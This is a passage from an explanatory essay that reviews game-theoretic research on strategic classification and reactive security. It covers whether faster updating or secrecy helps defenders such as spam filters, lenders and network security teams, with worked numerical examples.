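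½[(1 − *w*)² + *m*²*w*²].

The first part comes from neglecting honest information and the second from believing the inflation. The platform's best weight is *w* = 1/(1 + *m*²), and each seller's score rises by *mw*. Suppose sellers can inflate by at most 3.

| | Slow platform (leads) | Fast platform (follows) |
|---|---|---|
| Sellers' inflation | 3 | 1 |
| Weight on the measure | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Rise in each seller's score | 0.3 | 0.5 |
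| Platform's extra error | 0.45 | 0.25 |

When the platform is slow, sellers inflate as much as they can, because the weight won't change in response. The platform expects this and almost ignores the measure. When the platform is fast, sellers know that more inflation will lower the weight. Their gain, *m*/(1 + *m*²), is highest at *m* = 1, so they stop there. The platform can then trust the measure more, and both sides benefit. If sellers can't inflate by more than 1, speed makes no difference.

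This result depends on the sellers acting together, because the model gives them a single collective choice. A lone seller among thousands has almost no effect on the weight, so each would do better by inflating to the limit, whatever the others did. The fast platform would then end up with the same outcome as the slow one. Zrnic and colleagues cite a real case of coordination, in which drivers for ride-sharing apps logged off together so that the pricing algorithm would detect a shortage and raise fares. A large spam operation could also act as a single player, but a crowd of small ones probably couldn't.

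Another weakness of the linear example is that all sellers inflate by the same amount, so a platform that could subtract a constant from every score would cancel the inflation at either speed. This objection applies less to the logistic version, because only some people in it alter their features.

Zrnic and colleagues tested the logistic version on simulated data. They drew 100 people at a time and let the slower side update 50,000 times, with 200 updates by the faster side for each of the slower side's updates. When people could move their features by up to 2 units and either 10 or 50 percent deserved a positive result, both sides did better with the attackers leading. When 90 percent deserved one, or when the limit was 1 unit, both orders of play led to the same result. In other simulations, people faced a penalty for changing their features instead of a limit. Both sides again did better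 with the attackers leading when the penalty was low, and the difference disappeared when the penalty and the share of deserving people were both high. Simulations like these can test the mathematics, but not how real spammers learn.

In a contest where one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, the follower never does worse than it would as leader, so a defender can't be hurt by adapting fast enough to become the follower. The attackers wouldn't benefit, though. Both sides can benefit only if their interests partly overlap, as when honest sellers and the platform both want the measure to be meaningful. The attackers may also choose their own pace. If both sides want to lead, each may try to move more slowly than the other, and Zrnic and colleagues point out that they might then never interact.

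### When speed or secrecy backfires

Couto, Barsotti and Santos (2025), in *Collective dynamics of strategic classification*, found a setting in which faster updating hurts the institutions that do it. They modeled many competing lenders, each with either a moderate or a strict standard. Applicants who can't repay may fake their details cheaply or spend more to improve their finances. Applicants who can repay get loans from moderate lenders as they are, but have to spend money to satisfy strict ones. Among both lenders and applicants, strategies that earn more than average become more common.

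With one set of parameters, the process can settle into either of two outcomes. In one, every lender is strict, good applicants pay the extra cost, and lenders turn the fakers away and make 17 per applicant. In the other, every lender is moderate, the fakers get loans, and lenders make 9.5 per applicant. When lenders adapted at the same pace as applicants, 30 percent of starting points led to the moderate outcome, which is worse for lenders. That share rose to 52 percent when lenders adapted five times as fast.

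Based on the equations, the likely reason is that a strict lender at first turns away good customers who haven't yet adapted, so moderate lenders earn more. Slow lenders stay strict long enough for those customers to adapt, after which strictness pays, while fast lenders abandon it too soon. Couto and colleagues suggest that their result differs from that of Zrnic and colleagues because their model has a population of decision-makers instead of one. A single bank could decide to wait for its customers to adapt, but competing banks that copy whichever bank is currently earning the most can't. The numbers are illustrative and don't come from real loans.

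Defenders who can't win by speed may try secrecy, as Gmail did with its scores. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) studies the case where people can't see the current rule but know all the earlier ones, as when universities publish last year's cutoffs. People aim at a weighted average of the old rules, with less weight on older ones. In the worst case, the decision-maker makes many times more mistakes than with an open rule.

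The extra mistakes come from applicants who change their features without gaining anything. Applicants who can see the current rule and know they can't satisfy it have no reason to change, so the decision-maker learns from their true features. Applicants working from last year's rule may disguise themselves anyway, fail, and leave the decision-maker with misleading data. If 20 kinds of applicant can make themselves look alike, the number of mistakes can grow by a factor of about 20. Applicants' long memories can also multiply the number of mistakes. If they give each rule 0.9 times as much weight as the one that replaced it, the factor is about 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10.

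Shao and colleagues proved these limits for decision-makers who never randomize, in cases where some rule would classify everyone correctly. They also assumed that applicants know every past rule exactly. The result shows a drawback of secrecy that a defender could easily overlook, but it doesn't show that Gmail should publish its scores, because a spammer who sees only which messages arrive knows far less than these applicants do.

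Another question is how much a leader can learn from a follower who has a secret and knows that the leader is learning. For example, a customer who expects a shop to raise its prices for anyone who pays readily has a reason to refuse a good offer today. Albert, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?*, found that learning does help the leader in the average case, even if the follower can use any strategy. Earlier work on pricing had suggested that the leader can't learn effectively from such a follower.

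### Reacting in full view

*A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security* (Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2009) compares a defender who learns from attacks with one who plans a defense in advance and sticks to it. Security experts often recommend planning ahead and dismiss reacting as chasing one bug after another.

The model represents an organization's systems as points joined by lines, called *edges*. An edge might stand for breaking into a web server from outside, or for moving from that server to a customer database. An attack is a path along one or more edges, and the attacker collects a reward at each point reached. The defender has a fixed budget to divide among the edges. Spending *d* on an edge raises the attacker's cost of using it by *d*/*w*, where *w* measures how hard the edge is to defend. An edge with a larger *w* therefore needs more money for the same protection.

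In each round, the defender divides the budget, the attacker sees the division and chooses a path, and the defender then sees the path. The defender doesn't know the rewards, or that an edge exists until the attacker uses it. The attacker can know everything, including the rule the defender will follow in reacting.

The rule is short. Let *N* be the number of past attacks that used an edge. The defender gives the edge a weight of

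(1/β)^(*N*/*w*),

where β is between 0 and 1, and divides the budget in proportion to the weights. If β is 0.8 and *w* is 1, each attack multiplies the edge's weight by 1.25. After three attacks on one edge and one on another, the first gets 61 percent of the budget and the second 39 percent. With β close to 1 the defender hardly reacts, and with β close to 0 a single extra attack can move nearly the whole budget. Barth and colleagues bring β closer to 1 as the game goes on. With two edges, each new attack multiplies a weight by about 1.12 after 100 rounds and by about 1.01 after 10,000.

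They measure the attacker's success by the total reward divided by the total cost, and compare it with what the attacker would have achieved against the best fixed division of the budget, chosen with hindsight. For any ε above zero, if the game lasts long enough,

return against the reactive defender ≤ (1 + ε) × return against the best fixed defense.

A related formula shows how fast the gap closes. With a budget *B*, *n* edges, *T* attacks and an average of *k* for 1/*w*, the attacker's extra profit per attack is at most

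*B*√(ln *n* / 2*T*) + *B*(ln *n* + *k*)/*T*.

Suppose two equal edges lead to the same reward, and *B* and *w* are both 1. After 100 attacks, the formula gives 0.076. The best fixed defense makes the attacker pay at least 0.5 per attack, so the attacker's return against the reactive defender is at most 18 percent higher than against that fixed defense. After about 240 attacks, the difference is at most 10 percent.

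### Why chasing the last attack fails

A defender can also overreact in the same two-edge example. Suppose the defender always moves the whole budget to the edge that the attacker used last. An attacker who alternates between the edges then always hits the undefended one and pays nothing. If the defender had instead split the budget evenly and left it there, the same attacker would have paid 500 over 1,000 attacks.

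Counting every past attack isn't enough to prevent this. If the defender puts the whole budget on whichever edge has the higher count, an attacker who knows the rule always attacks the other edge and again pays nothing. Moving only part of the budget helps. With β fixed at 0.9 and both edges known from the start, the budget split moves between 50–50 and about 53–47 against the alternating attacker, who pays about 487 over 1,000 attacks.

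No reactive rule can close the gap completely. Barth and colleagues prove this with an attacker who tosses a coin to choose between the two edges. Past attacks don't help predict the next one, so any defender who spends the whole budget costs the attacker 1/2 per attack on average. But over 10,000 tosses, one edge will typically be attacked about 80 more times than the other. A fixed defender who knew in advance which edge that would be would have cost the attacker about 5,040 instead of 5,000.

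That comparison favors the fixed defender, who in practice has to guess. If a network has 20 equally exposed servers and only one holds anything valuable, a planner who doesn't know which one has to protect all 20 equally, which gives the attacker 20 times the return they would get if the planner had known. A reactive defender learns which server matters by seeing where the attacks go. Barth and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a company finds five equally serious flaws in its product. If it planned ahead, it would spend equally on all five, but if it reacts to attacks, it can concentrate on the flaw that criminals are using.

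They advise defenders to invest in detecting attacks, make the security team able to shift its effort quickly, and avoid overreacting to the latest attack. They suggest giving attacks exponentially less weight as they age, although the rule in their proofs weights old and new attacks equally.

The result holds only if no single attack is catastrophic, because the defender must survive long enough to learn. The theft of OPM's background files broke that condition, since the agency couldn't protect the files once they were stolen. The defender must also be able to move the budget freely. A manager can reassign staff from firewalls to databases fairly cheaply, but can't hire programmers with money already spent on hardware.

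Barth and colleagues also deliberately exclude contests fought patch by patch. In their model, spending on defense makes an edge steadily more expensive to attack but never closes it. A patch does nothing until it is ready, then completely blocks the flaw on machines where it is installed. They argue that, from a manager's perspective, the effects of many patches add up to a roughly gradual increase in protection. The theorem therefore supports shifting staff towards the systems that attackers favor, but it doesn't address whether to release a particular patch today or next week.

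Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Online Learning in Stackelberg Security Games with Time-Varying Attack Intensities*, prove a similar guarantee for a defender who protects targets at random, such as a patrol with an unpredictable schedule. The attackers know the probabilities but not where the patrol will be on a given day. The number of attackers, their goals and how many targets each can hit may change from round to round. Unlike Barth and colleagues' defender, this one knows in advance what each type of attacker wants, but sees only the combined result of the attacks. Over *T* rounds, the defender's total shortfall compared with the best fixed schedule grows no faster than √*T*, and no method can improve on that rate in general. If the game is 100 times as long, the guaranteed average shortfall per round falls to a tenth. An earlier method, for a defender with limited feedback facing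 one attacker at a time, guaranteed only *T*^(2/3). Over a million rounds, ignoring constants, that is a total shortfall of about 10,000 rather than 1,000.

### Why the models disagree

The models give different advice mainly because they make different assumptions about what the attacker already knows. The thief's only reason to ignore the faulty lock is that using it would inform the guard. Barth and colleagues' attacker sees every division of the budget before attacking and may know all the rewards, so the attacker learns nothing new from an update. In the earlier comparison between acting fast and waiting, *F* − *S* was the extra loss from what an attacker learns when the defender reacts quickly. Barth and colleagues in effect set it to zero, leaving only the harm from waiting.

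Their defender still has a reason to hold back, because reacting too strongly lets the attacker steer the defense. This problem has nothing to do with secrecy. Smaller adjustments would help, but irregular delays or a cover story wouldn't, though they might help someone who is protecting a secret.

This is consistent with the finding that a fast follower never does worse when the two sides' interests are directly opposed, because "fast" means something different in each case. The spam filter retrains many times while the spammers are still sending the same week's messages, so its response affects the attack that prompted it. Barth and colleagues' defender can respond only after an attack is over. If the attacker on the two edges had to keep using the same edge for a week, a defender who moved the whole budget there within an hour would impose a cost of almost 1 per attack, twice what an even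 split achieves. If each attack lasts a minute, the same policy imposes no cost. Moving the whole budget at once is therefore sensible against a long campaign but dangerous against a series of short attacks.

Most real attackers know more than the guard and less than Barth and colleagues' attacker, and defenders can only guess how much more. *A 2-Person Game with Lack of Information on 1½ Sides* (Sorin and Zamir, 1985) studies a player who knows the true state but is unsure what the opponent believes about it. Aumann and Maschler's result no longer holds there, and the game generally has no value. The highest payoff the informed player can guarantee is below the lowest payoff the opponent can hold them to, and where the payoff falls between the two depends on how well each side guesses the other's strategy.
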